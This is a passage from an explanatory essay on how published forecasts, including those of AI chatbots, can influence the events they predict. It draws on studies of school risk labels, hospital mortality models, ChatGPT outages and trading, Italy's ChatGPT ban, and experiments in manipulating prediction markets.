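To measure that, the researchers used a *cut-off design*, or regression discontinuity, which compares pupils just above and just below a threshold. The department added a margin of about 3 percentage points to each pupil's predicted chance of graduating, and gave the high-risk label if the total was below 78.5 per cent. The effect of the label at the cut-off is

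τ = E[Y(high) − Y(moderate) | u = 0.785]

where u is the predicted chance including the margin. Y(high) is 1 if the pupil would graduate on time with a high-risk label and 0 if not, Y(moderate) is the same for a moderate-risk label, and E takes the average. To estimate τ, the researchers fitted one straight line to the graduation rates of pupils just below the cut-off and another to those just above it, then measured the gap between the lines where they met the cut-off. The design fails if something else that affects graduation also changes at exactly that score.

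The analysis used the 1,888 pupils within one percentage point of the cut-off, in districts that logged in to the system at least once a year. The high-risk label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2.0 to 11.6. At the other cut-off, receiving a moderate-risk label instead of a low-risk one raised the rate by an estimated 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1.

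Neither result rules out an effect of zero, but this doesn't show that there was no influence. An effect of 4.8 points would be large, roughly the gap between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. With this much uncertainty, the study could reliably detect only effects of about 10 points or more.

Even a precise estimate of zero would have several possible explanations. The label's influence is its effect on the help a pupil receives, multiplied by the effect of that help on graduation. If a high-risk label raised the chance of tutoring by 20 percentage points, and tutoring raised the chance of graduating by 10 percentage points, the label would raise the chance of graduating by only 2 percentage points. The influence would be zero if either effect were zero.

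Wisconsin's records can't separate these two steps. About two-thirds of districts used the system regularly, and the department recommended, but didn't require, starting with high-risk pupils. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) adds that nobody systematically recorded what schools did in response.

The comparison could also miss influence that doesn't depend on the label. A counsellor who looked at the predicted probability would treat pupils just above and just below the cut-off alike, even if the prediction greatly affected how the counsellor treated both. The result also applies only to pupils near the cut-off, as in any comparison of this kind.

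Pupils graduated more often than the system predicted, as one would expect if its warnings led to successful help, but a poorly calibrated model could also produce this result. White pupils with a predicted chance of around 35 per cent graduated about 80 per cent of the time. That 45-point gap is far larger than the estimated effect of a label, so most of it probably came from poor calibration.

Perdomo and colleagues also describe a randomised trial of warning systems in 73 schools with about 38,000 pupils. After a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly in the schools that received a system, but the systems had no effect on suspensions or low grades. The schools found the systems hard to adopt, so the trial is better evidence about introducing a warning system than about acting on its warnings.

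### Predictions of death

Hospitals can act on a score more directly, by giving or withholding treatment when the score crosses a threshold. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts two examples. If a model predicts that a patient will soon return to hospital, staff may provide follow-up care that keeps the patient well. If a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors may stop life-saving treatment and concentrate on comfort, and the patient then dies.

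If doctors withdraw treatment because a model predicts that a patient will die, and the patient dies, the death counts as a correct prediction in the records, although nobody knows whether the patient would have lived with treatment. A model that learns from these records may then give similar patients a lower chance of survival. Withdrawing treatment that could not have worked does not affect survival, so the danger depends on how often doctors withdraw treatment that would have helped.

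The table uses invented numbers to illustrate the earlier example of radiotherapy for dying cancer patients, in which fast-growing tumours respond better to treatment. There are 100 patients with each type of tumour, and the model ranks those with slow-growing tumours as more likely to survive for six months. The last column shows the model's discrimination score, which measures how well it ranks the patients.

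| Who receives radiotherapy | Slow-growing tumours: alive after six months | Fast-growing tumours: alive after six months | Total alive | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 60 | 40 | 100 | 0.60 |
| Only patients with slow-growing tumours | 60 | 20 | 80 | 0.71 |
| Only patients with fast-growing tumours | 58 | 40 | 98 | 0.59 |

If the hospital follows the model and treats only the patients with the better outlook, 20 more people die, but the model's score rises. If it instead treats only the patients with the worse outlook, just as many people avoid the side effects and two more die, but the score falls slightly. A hospital that chose among the three policies by this score would pick the worst one.

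Retraining the model on the new records would restore its calibration and hide the harm. It would then predict 20 per cent survival instead of 40 for patients with fast-growing tumours, which would seem to give doctors a better reason to withhold treatment.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a change in discrimination can still be informative if the old treatment policy is known. Suppose a hospital now treats only patients with a good outlook. If it used to treat everyone, discrimination can rise only because the untreated patients are doing worse. If it used to treat nobody, a rise means that treatment has helped the patients who now receive it. These conclusions depend on the simple conditions of their theorems, including an unchanged mix of patients, and they recommend this reasoning only for judging models that hospitals have already used without a proper trial.

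For a new model, they recommend randomly choosing which caregivers can see its predictions and comparing their patients' outcomes.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues used mathematics and simulated patients, and Fybish and Susnjak's two cases are illustrations. Their work shows that an accurate model can do harm, but not how often real models have done so. Some of the conditions for such harm exist in practice. Doctors use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer, such as the Manchester score, specifically to avoid aggressive treatment of patients with a poor outlook. This shortens lives only if the treatment would have worked.

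### Who acts and what else they know

If a hospital rule withholds treatment from patients who score below a threshold, the score affects their care even if no doctor finds it persuasive. Wisconsin's counsellors, by contrast, could ignore the scores they received. A homeowner can follow a Zestimate immediately by changing the asking price, but a buyer must also agree to the sale price, which may be one reason sale prices respond less to Zestimates than asking prices do.

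How much a valuation influences people probably also depends on what other information they have. Before listing, an owner may have few other figures, while a buyer can see the asking price and visit the home. Yu found that people relied more on the Zestimate when their private information made it harder to agree on a price.

*Unequal Impact of Zestimate on the Housing Market* reports that Zestimates are less accurate in poor neighbourhoods, yet buyers and sellers there gained more from them because they had been more uncertain about what homes were worth. This suggests that a forecast can matter most where it is least accurate, although the study measured gains rather than how prices responded.

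The same may be true of general-purpose AI forecasters. A chatbot's estimate of whether a small private company will fail might be the only one a supplier can find, whereas its forecast for a presidential election competes with polls and betting markets. If the supplier's software refused credit to any company above a certain predicted risk, the forecast would affect the company even if no one believed it.

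## What happens to markets when ChatGPT goes down

Outside researchers can't switch off a chatbot's answers about some companies and leave the rest on, but chatbots sometimes fail without warning. When ChatGPT goes down during trading hours, everyone who uses it for share advice loses it at the same moment. Economists can then compare trading during the failure with trading at the same time on earlier days.

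On 20 March 2023, ChatGPT stopped working at 12.41 p.m. New York time and was still down when the stock market closed at 4 p.m. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) divides that afternoon into 40 five-minute periods and compares each share's trading with its trading in the same periods on the five previous trading days, excluding 15 March, which had its own outage. This comparison removes the effects of the market's daily rhythm and of lasting differences between companies.

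The design works only if outages are unrelated to the market. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published enough detail to identify the causes of 11 of the 21 outages in the study. These causes included software bugs, database trouble and power failures at a data centre, none of which is likely to depend on share prices.

Like withholding a forecast, an outage shows only the difference between advice and silence.

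### Less trading and calmer prices

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?*, found that trading in American shares fell significantly during ChatGPT outages. They studied eight outages between February and August 2023, during which volume fell by about 10 per cent, according to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*. The fall began about 30 minutes into an outage, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT for research rather than to place orders. It was larger for companies that had just released news, which gave investors more to interpret.

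Ten per cent is a lot for a product less than a year old, but the figure is based on only eight outages, so a few unusually quiet afternoons could have inflated it.

Xiaoxue He studied 21 ChatGPT outages from 2023 and 2024, which lasted between 16 minutes and a full trading day. She looked at 2,340 American stocks that are popular with retail investors, meaning individuals who trade with their own money. Market data don't name the traders, so she identified retail orders by the discount of a fraction of a cent that brokers usually give them. During outages, retail volume fell by 5.6 per cent and the number of retail trades fell by 6.3 per cent.

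As a placebo test, she repeated the analysis as if each outage had happened a day earlier. The estimated effects of these imaginary outages were not statistically significant, but they had the same sign as the effects of the real outages and were about half as large. Trading may therefore have been declining slightly before ChatGPT went down.

### Whether ChatGPT makes investors agree

The paper also argues that ChatGPT makes investors' beliefs more alike. The main evidence is that shares moved together less when ChatGPT was unavailable. The strongest common pattern in five-minute price changes accounted for 17.0 per cent of their variation across the market in normal periods and 11.4 per cent during outages. Within industries, the figures were 20.8 and 14.1 per cent.

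Price swings also shrank. The market-wide part fell by 27.5 per cent, the industry-wide part by 20.6 per cent and the company-specific part by 12.1 per cent. In absolute terms, the company-specific part fell most because it was much larger to begin with.

Her explanation draws on an older theory about amateur investors. If a thousand people each misjudge a company in their own way, the mistaken buyers and sellers largely cancel out, but their mistakes add up if they have all asked the same chatbot and received similar answers. If those answers are wrong in the same direction about many companies, an investor can't escape the resulting swings by owning many different shares.

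The evidence on trading itself is thinner. If ChatGPT were steering its users in the same direction, retail orders for a given share should be more lopsided towards buying or selling when it is working. She found no detectable difference. The balance between buying and selling fluctuated less when ChatGPT was available, but by less than 2 per cent of its usual level. She also measures disagreement indirectly, taking unusually heavy trading in a share as a sign that investors disagree about it. These measures rose during the same outages in which retail trading fell.

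Many of these results could also appear if the outages happened to fall on quiet afternoons. When little is happening in the economy, people trade less, the market moves less and shares move together less. There is no obvious reason for outages to follow this pattern, and leaving out four that overlapped with major economic announcements barely changed the fall in retail trading. But her 1.56 million observations come from only 21 outages, and a calm afternoon affects every share in the sample. For market-wide swings, the effective sample size is much closer to 21 than to 1.56 million.

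Even if ChatGPT does make investors agree, they may be agreeing on something true. *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (Koziatek, 2025) reports that retail trading around companies' earnings calls has looked more like professional trading since ChatGPT's release. That could mean amateurs now understand the calls better.

Later price movements help to separate good information from shared mistakes, because a fall caused by real bad news should last, while an overreaction should reverse. In normal periods, heavy retail selling was followed by further price falls over the next 5 to 15 minutes, but the relationship had reversed three to five days later. This pattern weakened during outages, as expected if ChatGPT contributes to overreaction. However, most of the changes were significant only at the 10 per cent level, which is looser than the usual 5 per cent.

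Heavy retail buying, by contrast, came before price rises that showed no sign of reversing within five days. A table in He's conference slides also shows that three days after heavy buying during an outage, prices had done significantly worse than after heavy buying at normal times. In the text of her paper, she reports no significant outage effect on buying. She concentrates on selling because people can usually sell only what they already own, which she thinks ties selling decisions more closely to information. Still, the buying results fit better with ChatGPT helping investors than with it misleading them.

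### Better information or shared mistakes

The two outage studies agree on much of what happened but explain it differently. Both found that during outages, each trade moved prices less and prices varied less. Cheng, Lin and Zhao conclude that well-informed investors were trading less. Dealers adjust their prices most when they suspect that the other trader knows something they don't, so prices should move less when fewer informed investors are trading. Xiaoxue He concludes instead that retail investors had stopped making the same mistakes at the same time.

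| Without ChatGPT | Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 8 outages | He, 21 outages |
|---|---|---|
| Trading volume | About 10% lower, all investors | 5.6% lower, retail investors |
| Effect of a trade on the price | Smaller | 15% smaller |
| Price swings | Smaller | About 9% smaller |
| Explanation | Less informed trading | Less shared overreaction |

Calmer prices during an outage can't show which explanation is right, because both predict them. Cheng, Lin and Zhao also found that AI-assisted trading made share prices more informative in the long run. They treated a large fall in a company's trading during outages as a sign that many of its investors used AI, as they explain in an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2024). The long-run result is less secure than the fall in volume. The outages happened by accident, but investors chose which companies to research with ChatGPT, and those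 companies may have differed in other ways.

Both explanations could be right about different people. Chong reports that in the eight-outage study, volume fell more among institutions than among retail investors. In *Generative AI and Asset Management*, Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) estimated how closely funds' trades followed signals that ChatGPT extracted from companies' conference calls. Hedge funds that relied more on AI earned an extra 2 to 4 per cent a year after adjusting for risk, while other investment companies saw no significant gain. ChatGPT could therefore improve the judgement of a hedge fund with skilled analysts and still lead many amateur investors into the same error.

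The two studies could also both be right, but about different periods. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* presents a model in which chatbots add information to the market but also lead people to make the same errors. As more investors adopt them, prices first become more accurate and then less so. The paper estimates that the gains peaked around October 2023, about ten and a half months after ChatGPT's launch. All eight of Cheng, Lin and Zhao's outages came before then, while Xiaoxue He's continued through 2024. Comparing her earlier outages with her later ones would test this explanation, although each group would be very small.

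What people want from a chatbot may also matter. Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues compared two websites where investors post about shares. On Seeking Alpha, where AI-assisted posts leaned towards analysis, AI use was associated with better-informed retail trading. On WallStreetBets, AI-assisted posts were more emotional and were followed by heavier trading and larger price swings. These are correlations, since people chose whether to use AI, but they give reason to doubt that AI advice always has the same effect on markets.

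### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy after the country's data protection authority objected to its handling of personal data. Access returned on 28 April. The ban was unexpected and had nothing to do with the stock market, so it was another natural experiment, one that lasted far longer than any outage.

Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that during Italy's ban on ChatGPT, shares in Italian companies whose work ChatGPT could most easily assist did about 9 per cent worse than shares in less exposed companies. They used similar companies elsewhere in Europe to check for Europe-wide trends.

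This result is little evidence about the influence of forecasts. If a consulting firm's employees use ChatGPT to write reports, a ban makes them less productive, and investors will pay less for the firm's shares even if they have never asked a chatbot about the firm. The shares of Expert.AI, an Italian company that had recently built OpenAI's technology into its product, fell by about 8 per cent on the day of the announcement. The exposed companies' shares also did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned, perhaps because investors feared further regulation.

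The published version of the study, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), focuses on financial analysts, who forecast companies' earnings. It compares Italian and foreign analysts covering the same company, so changes in the company's productivity can't explain differences between them. During Italy's ban on ChatGPT, the Italian analysts published fewer forecasts. The ban also made forecasts less accurate. So an AI can influence a market through the forecasts of people who use it, even if no investor sees its answers.

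The gap between buying and selling prices, which dealers widen when they fear trading with someone better informed, grew during Italy's ban but shrank during the American outages. This may be because the ban lasted longer. In a two-hour outage, investors who rely on ChatGPT stop trading for a while, but public information stays much the same. Over a month, analysts publish less and everyone knows less. The University at Buffalo's *When AI reads the fine print, markets begin to shift* fits the Italian result. It reports that trading costs fell after ChatGPT's release for companies with detailed filings that AI can help people interpret.

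Another study of the ban, by Even-Tov, Lourie and Nekrasov, is harder to reconcile with the idea that ChatGPT makes markets move together. According to He's summary, investors' holdings became more correlated and their portfolios more volatile during the ban. ChatGPT may have been helping people spread their money across different kinds of company, which would reduce each investor's risk even if it also made investors more alike.

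Italians could get around the ChatGPT ban with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. Programmers' output recovered within days, and searches for VPNs rose. The ban probably affected large companies more, because they often restrict what employees can install.

### Which advice and which chatbot

If ChatGPT users switch to Claude or Gemini during an outage, a study of ChatGPT outages will underestimate the influence of chatbots as a whole. *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* (LeCompte, 2026) describes a newer study by Lu, Xu and Vulicevic that covers outages of all three chatbots from March 2023 to November 2025. The newer study separates severe failures of one provider from failures of several at once, when switching is harder, and examines how share prices react to news.

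Newer data matter because retail investors' use of AI is growing quickly. eToro's *US Retail Investors Flock to AI Tools* (2025) reports that 30 per cent of 1,000 American retail investors used AI to choose or change their investments, up from about 17 per cent a year earlier. Xiaoxue He's figure of over 40 per cent for the same use rests partly on an older eToro survey, *Four in ten U.S. retail investors use or are open to using*, which also counts people who were only willing to try AI.

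None of the outage studies observes what investors asked ChatGPT or what it answered. Li's *Interpreting the Stock Market Depends on How Well You Interact* covers both for 1.7 million questions about shares on a Chinese AI platform. Of those questions, 77.6 per cent involved connecting pieces of information, such as explaining why something had happened or comparing two companies. An outage removes this kind of help as well as any forecasts.

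On the Chinese platform, shares tended to do better on days when the AI's answers about them were more positive, especially when users liked the answers. Li and his co-authors don't claim that the answers moved prices. One of them, Fan Wu, told CUHK Business School that the AI "aggregates and echoes existing market sentiment", but added that users who trust the answers may act on them and push prices up. Seeing the answers therefore isn't enough to tell whether they influenced prices or anticipated them.

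In *The Double-Edged Mind*, researchers randomly assigned 374 people a chatbot, a search engine or no extra source before they made investment decisions. Those with the chatbot were significantly more likely to buy shares and to keep them. They were also more inclined to seek confirmation of what they already thought, which would tend to preserve differences between investors. The experiment did not vary the forecasts the chatbot gave.

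In *When Machines Disagree*, Cheng, Hu and Li (2026) come closer to measuring the effect of what chatbots say. They asked models from six providers how news headlines from 2023 and 2024 would affect share prices. The models often disagreed. When the cinema chain AMC sold its stake in a Saudi joint venture, four models expected AMC's shares to rise the next day, and two, including OpenAI's, expected them to fall.

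Shares on which the models disagreed more did worse over the following week. The usual explanation is that when opinions differ and betting against a share is difficult, optimists set the price, which later falls. The link between disagreement and later performance was 67 per cent weaker during ChatGPT outages, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT's opinions. But the researchers themselves wrote the questions put to the models, so they don't know what any investor read.

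Cheng, Hu and Li's data could support a more direct test of self-fulfilling influence. The models' average opinion of a headline predicted the share's return the next day. If this is partly because people trade on what ChatGPT tells them, the prediction should be less accurate during outages than at other times. They report this comparison for the models' disagreement but not for their average opinion.

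### What an AI company could measure

An AI company could isolate a forecast's effect if it could match its logs of questions and answers to users' trades and compare people who happened to receive different forecasts for the same share. A stockbroker with its own chatbot already has both kinds of record. Blankespoor, Croom and Grant analysed more than 40,000 questions that investors put to a chatbot on a large brokerage platform, but used the questions to describe what investors ask.

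To measure the effect on prices, the company would need to randomise by share instead of by user. Suppose it withheld half of its favourable forecasts at random and compared the next day's returns. In Cheng, Hu and Li's data, daily returns have a standard deviation of 5.96 percentage points, and a one-standard-deviation improvement in the models' average opinion goes with a return 0.13 points higher. If publishing a favourable forecast caused a rise of that size, the number of forecasts needed in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it would be

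N = 15.7 × (5.96 / 0.13)² ≈ 33,000

If the AI made 2,000 favourable forecasts a day and the company withheld half of them, the experiment would take about 33 trading days. Detecting an influence a third as large would take nine times as long. The company should also check prices a week later, since a rise that soon disappears would suggest overreaction.

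## Records and experiments from forecasting platforms

Most questions on a forecasting platform resolve to yes or no, whereas a share price keeps moving and never reaches a final value. Researchers can therefore compare large numbers of published probabilities with what happened.

Metaculus asks its users for probabilities and combines them into a single Community Prediction, as its *Less Noise, More Truth* explains. Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold are prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 costs 70 cents, the implied probability is 70 per cent. Polymarket and Kalshi use real money, and people bet billions of dollars on them during the 2026 World Cup, according to Servan-Schreiber's *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* (2026). Manifold uses a play currency called mana, and its users write and settle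 most of the questions.

### A million forecasts

Justin Dickerson, Michael Gilead and colleagues checked the calibration of all four platforms in a 2026 study in PNAS. They analysed 1,014,122 forecasts made over ten years on 12 subjects, including elections, technology and security, according to Blizovsky (2026) in *Research from Tel Aviv University*. The forecasts were made anywhere from hours to years before the outcome was known. The main result, quoted by Tabarrok (2026) in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, was that events given a probability of p per cent happened about p per cent of the time.

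The average hides some consistent errors. Blizovsky reports that forecasts were too high for military conflict, international relations and technology, and too low for elections. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) analysed 292 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. On Kalshi, calibration varied with the subject and the time left before the event, and the effect of time differed between subjects.

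None of this measures influence, because forecasts can be calibrated whether or not they change anything. Wars could happen less often than forecast because warnings led governments to prevent some of them, or because frightened traders overestimated the danger. Gilead discusses how emotions skew security forecasts in an interview with the newspaper Globes (Weisberg, 2026, *The Researcher Who Checked a Million Bets*). Forecasts about technology were also too high, and few companies would cancel a product because a public forecast gave it a high chance of launching. A general tendency to overestimate the chance of dramatic events therefore seems a better explanation than self-defeating warnings. To settle the matter, the researchers would have needed to compare these questions with similar ones that had no public forecast.

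An earlier version of the study, *The knowability of the future*, emphasises that even early forecasts, made when little information was available, were calibrated. The researchers took this as a sign that people can know more about the future than is often assumed. Early forecasts also have the most time to affect events, but that influence could explain their calibration only on questions where readers can partly control the outcome.

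### How long a false price lasts

Some researchers have moved prices at random to see how people respond. Camerer (1998), in *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, did this at racetracks, where a horse's odds shorten as people put more money on it. He placed bets of $500 and $1,000, cancelled them before the race, and compared each horse with another at similar odds. His bets visibly moved the odds. Some people seemed to bet the same way while others bet against him, and their reactions roughly offset each other. The effect disappeared within about 20 minutes.

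Between December 2023 and April 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, randomly divided 817 Manifold questions into three groups. They bet enough to raise the probability of each question in one group by five percentage points and to lower it by five in another, and they left those bets in place. They placed no bets on the third group. They skipped any question that would have required a bet of more than 200 mana, which users could convert into a $2 donation to charity at the time.

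The bets created a 10-point gap between the raised and lowered groups. The gap was 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days, and 5.6 after 60 days. A stranger could therefore shift a public forecast for two months by spending $2 or less.

Rasooly and Rozzi's explanation is that some traders think a false price is wrong and bet against it, which pushes it back, while others assume it reflects information they lack and revise their own opinions, which keeps it where it is. In their simulations, when traders never revised their opinions, the price returned about 40 per cent of the way, because traders who disagree about an event and dislike risk bet too little to restore it fully. When traders simply adopted the price as their opinion, it did not return at all.

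Prices recovered faster on questions with more recent trading. They also seemed to recover faster when Metaculus had a forecast for the same event, moving 47 per cent of the way back in a week, compared with 23 per cent for other questions. This difference could be due to chance. An independent AI forecast might steady a market in the same way, but one that copies the market would not. As *The copier line* explains, AI systems tested on ForecastBench receive a market price recorded ten days before their forecasts are due. If that price is wrong, an AI may pass the error on to people who have never visited the market.

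The effect also appeared in markets that used real money. When Manifold briefly offered contracts in a currency that users could exchange for dollars, Rasooly and Rozzi moved 110 prices by four points each, at an average cost of $15.72. The gap was still there six days later. It shrank faster than in the main experiment, perhaps because these markets were busier, but the sample was too small to be sure.

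Prices in large markets may be harder to move. Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, used winnings on Polymarket as a natural experiment. Someone who wins a bet on an election tends to bet part of the money in other markets they already follow, such as the weather in New York. Whether they win is mostly luck, so the extra money arrives for reasons unrelated to the weather. Decker found that this money changed neither prices nor accuracy in the short run. If the windfalls had moved prices, researchers could have used them to measure how prices affect events.

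### Whether the events moved too

People have time to act on a false price that lasts two months. Rasooly and Rozzi studied how random bets affect prices, but those bets also provide a small test of whether prices influence events.

Only 46 of the 817 questions had been settled after 60 days. Their final prices, which should be close to 0 or 100, averaged 8.6 points higher in the raised group than in the lowered group. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 27 points lower to 44 points higher, so the result is consistent with a large difference in either direction or none. The questions that Rasooly and Rozzi had left alone had the lowest final prices on average, which also suggests that chance affected the result.

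The experiment used questions due to be settled by the end of 2025, so most of the outcomes should now be known. The paper, dated March 2025, doesn't follow the events that far. Someone could easily count how many events happened in each group, but the result would not be very informative. With about 270 questions per group, and if half the events happened, the comparison would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 12 points. The bets moved the two groups' forecasts only 10 points apart. If each extra point in the forecast raised the chance of an event by half a point, the difference would be 5 points, and detecting it would take about 1,570 questions per group. Allowing for the starting prices would reduce these numbers somewhat.

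The questions were also poorly suited to testing for influence. Many concerned the American presidential election or the wars in Gaza and Ukraine, and an average of 27 people had traded on each question. A forecast seen by so few people would be unlikely to affect a war, so finding no effect would provide little evidence about a forecast with millions of readers.

### Reactions and interference

People's reactions to a public forecast can affect the event it predicts. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* cites a 2014 forecast that there might be 1.4 million cases of Ebola by early 2015. Far fewer occurred, and people later credited the forecast with helping to trigger the international response. If so, the forecast was self-defeating, but it wasn't exactly wrong, because it had assumed that nobody would do more to stop the epidemic.

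People with money at stake in a prediction market may also interfere with the event or with the report that settles the bet, even if the forecast persuades no one. In March 2026, people had bet more than $14 million on a Polymarket question about when Iran would strike Israel, and missiles that Israel intercepted didn't count. Emanuel Fabian, a reporter for The Times of Israel, wrote that a missile had hit open ground outside Jerusalem on 10 March. According to Techdirt's *Prediction Markets Promised Better Information* (2026), gamblers pressed him to change the report. An acquaintance of another journalist offered that journalist a share of his winnings for persuading Fabian, and someone who said he stood to lose $900,000 threatened Fabian's life. Fabian refused to change the report. Doing so might have changed who got paid, although the strike itself had already happened.

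Servan-Schreiber, who has worked on prediction markets for 25 years, also lists manipulated temperature readings among the recent scandals surrounding Polymarket and Kalshi. Such tampering changes the recorded temperature but does not affect the weather.

A well-timed bet doesn't prove that anyone interfered with the event. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* reports that in October 2025, bets on the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado surged hours before she won the Nobel Peace Prize, and that Norwegian officials investigated. The obvious suspicion is that somebody learned the result early, which would make the forecast more accurate without affecting who won.

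Reactions and interference can also combine. In 2017, a previously unknown pollster announced that the musician Kid Rock was leading Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan by 30 per cent to 26. An expert who investigated the poll believed that users of the betting site PredictIt had invented it, mainly as a prank but perhaps also to move prices. The price of a bet on Stabenow to win fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 the next day. Kid Rock shared the result and soon said he would take a "hard look" at running. He may have been considering it anyway, but if the poll encouraged him, a false forecast affected who might stand for election.

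To measure interference, a researcher must compare a question people can bet on with a similar one they can't. An AI company that publishes forecasts but takes no bets gives nobody a direct financial reason to interfere, so evidence from Polymarket could overstate how much the company's forecasts influence events. However, people may be betting elsewhere on the same events.

Removing money from prediction markets would remove one reason to cheat. Servan-Schreiber argues that the markets can work without it, based on an experiment he ran more than 20 years ago. Some people will still cheat for other reasons. A commenter on the article about forecasts that interfere with events recalls at least one case of manipulation on Metaculus, on a question whose answer depended on what users predicted.

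### Sorting the questions

Running an experiment on every question would waste effort, because many forecasts could not plausibly influence the outcome. A researcher can first ask who could affect the outcome, whether those people see the forecast, and whether they would act on it.

| Question | Who could affect the outcome? | Do they see the forecast? | Would they act on it? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
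| Will there be an eclipse this week? | Nobody | – | – | Leave it out |
| Will the hurricane come ashore in Florida? | Nobody | – | – | Use it as a placebo question |
| Will the central bank leave interest rates unchanged? | A few officials | Probably | Perhaps, to avoid surprising investors | Treat as possibly performative |
| Will this bank fail within a month? | Depositors, lenders and regulators | If the news reports it | Some would | Test for influence |

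An eclipse makes a poor placebo question because astronomers already know the answer. Every competent forecast is close to 0 or 100 per cent and correct, so even a badly designed test is unlikely to show an influence. A hurricane's path is better because it is uncertain and nobody can steer the storm. Researchers should avoid relying on a single thermometer if people are betting on its reading, as the recent tampering shows. They should use about as many placebo questions as real ones, since a small placebo test could miss a fault that affects the main result.

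Hanke and Koppl (2026), in *Big Players ravage prediction markets*, contrast hurricanes with the decisions of the US Federal Reserve, whose officials could in principle bet on interest rates and then set them. They report no case of this, but they point to two officials who traded shares or funds in 2020 while the Federal Reserve was supporting the markets. Officials who never bet might still hesitate to surprise investors, which would make a confident forecast partly self-fulfilling.

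The Federal Reserve normally makes eight interest-rate decisions a year. The randomised experiment described earlier needed 780 cases even with a fairly steep response curve, which would take almost a century at that rate. Researchers could combine decisions from many central banks, but they would then measure an average that might not apply to the Federal Reserve.

The wording of a bank-failure forecast affects how strongly it might influence depositors. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* mentions a market on "US bank failure by January 31?" as a useful way to monitor risk. Depositors who see a high probability in that market learn that some bank is in trouble but not which one, so they have less reason to withdraw their money than if the forecast named their bank. A forecast that does name a bank could make its failure more likely by leading uninsured depositors to start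 a run, or less likely by leading regulators to arrange a rescue in time to prevent one.

The answers in the table are judgements, and the easiest mistake is to assume that a forecast doesn't reach the people who could affect the outcome. A depositor who has never opened a forecasting website may hear its forecast on the radio or from a chatbot. So if enough similar questions exist, it is worth testing even a question whose forecast seems to influence the outcome only slightly.

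### Sealed forecasts

A platform can withhold forecasts at random to measure the effect of publication without publishing false forecasts. It learns more if it also records the forecasts it withholds. For each question, it would save a forecast, then randomly either publish it or seal it until the outcome is known. Good forecasts will match outcomes in both groups, but if outcomes match the published forecasts more closely than the sealed ones, the extra agreement comes from publication.

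Suppose people give each of many events a 40 per cent chance. An AI knows more and gives half of the events a 60 per cent chance and the other half a 20 per cent chance. Its forecasts are calibrated when nobody sees them. Publishing a forecast moves the event's chance by a quarter of the gap between the forecast and people's earlier estimate. A forecast of 60 per cent is 20 points above that estimate, so publishing it raises the event's chance by 5 points.

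| AI's forecast | Events that happen if sealed | Events that happen if published |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 65% |
| 20% | 20% | 15% |
| Difference | 40 points | 50 points |

The 10 extra points in the last row are the influence. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, the experiment would need about 590 questions in each of the four groups, or nearly 2,400 in total. If publication moved the probability of an event by only a twentieth of the distance, the experiment would need about 62,000 questions.

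The pattern also helps identify the kind of influence. A self-defeating forecast would make the difference smaller than 40 points. If events in both rows happened more often after publication, the attention would probably be making them more likely, whatever number was forecast, as when any forecast about a small bank makes depositors nervous.

The experiment would find no effect if people had already expected 60 and 20 per cent. That result would be correct for those forecasts, but a more surprising forecast might have had a large effect. The platform should therefore record what people expect before it publishes the forecasts, perhaps with a survey, and include plenty of questions on which the AI's forecast differs from theirs.

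The sealed forecasts must stay secret from everyone who could affect the outcome, including the platform's customers. The platform should post the questions in both halves, because just asking whether a bank will fail could worry people. It should publish or seal related forecasts together, because a published forecast about one bank may reveal the sealed forecast about its parent company. It should also use the same version of the AI throughout, or at least the same version for both halves at any one time.

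If an AI copies a Polymarket price, sealing its forecast doesn't keep that information from readers, because the price is already public. Half of the questions in each ForecastBench round come from databases instead of markets, and these would often be more suitable. However, some of them concern share prices, which already reflect what investors expect.

Prediction markets can't seal their prices, because traders need to see them. Metaculus could run the experiment by collecting users' probabilities without showing the combined forecast. An AI company could more easily include enough questions. Alexander notes that markets and Metaculus cover only a small sample of questions of general interest, whereas an AI can answer as many as the company can pay for.

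No platform appears to have run this experiment. Hiding every forecast for the first few days would not be a substitute, because all the forecasts would become public before the events, leaving no sealed group for comparison.

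## How influence grows with the audience

An experiment with sealed forecasts would measure an AI forecaster's influence on the audience it has at the time. If the audience later grows tenfold, the influence might grow tenfold, much more than tenfold, or hardly at all.

Influence depends on three things. The first is the audience share, the fraction of the people able to affect an outcome who see the forecast. The others are how far the forecast shifts each reader's behaviour and how sensitive the outcome is to that behaviour. When the effects are small, multiplying the three gives a good approximation:

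influence ≈ audience share × shift per reader × sensitivity of the outcome

Suppose a town has 100,000 households, and a forecast of a cold winter leads 5 per cent of the households that see it to buy a heater. Shops sell 500 extra heaters if a tenth of the town sees the forecast, and 1,000 if a fifth does. Influence grows in proportion to the audience because one household's purchase doesn't affect another's. Clicks on search results probably follow this pattern too, since people mostly search alone.

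Proportional growth also requires new readers to respond as strongly as the earlier ones. The first people to seek out a forecast may be the most inclined to act on it, in which case the average shift falls as the audience grows. Supply can also limit the forecast's influence, since the shops will run out of heaters if the whole town wants them.

### Outcomes with a threshold

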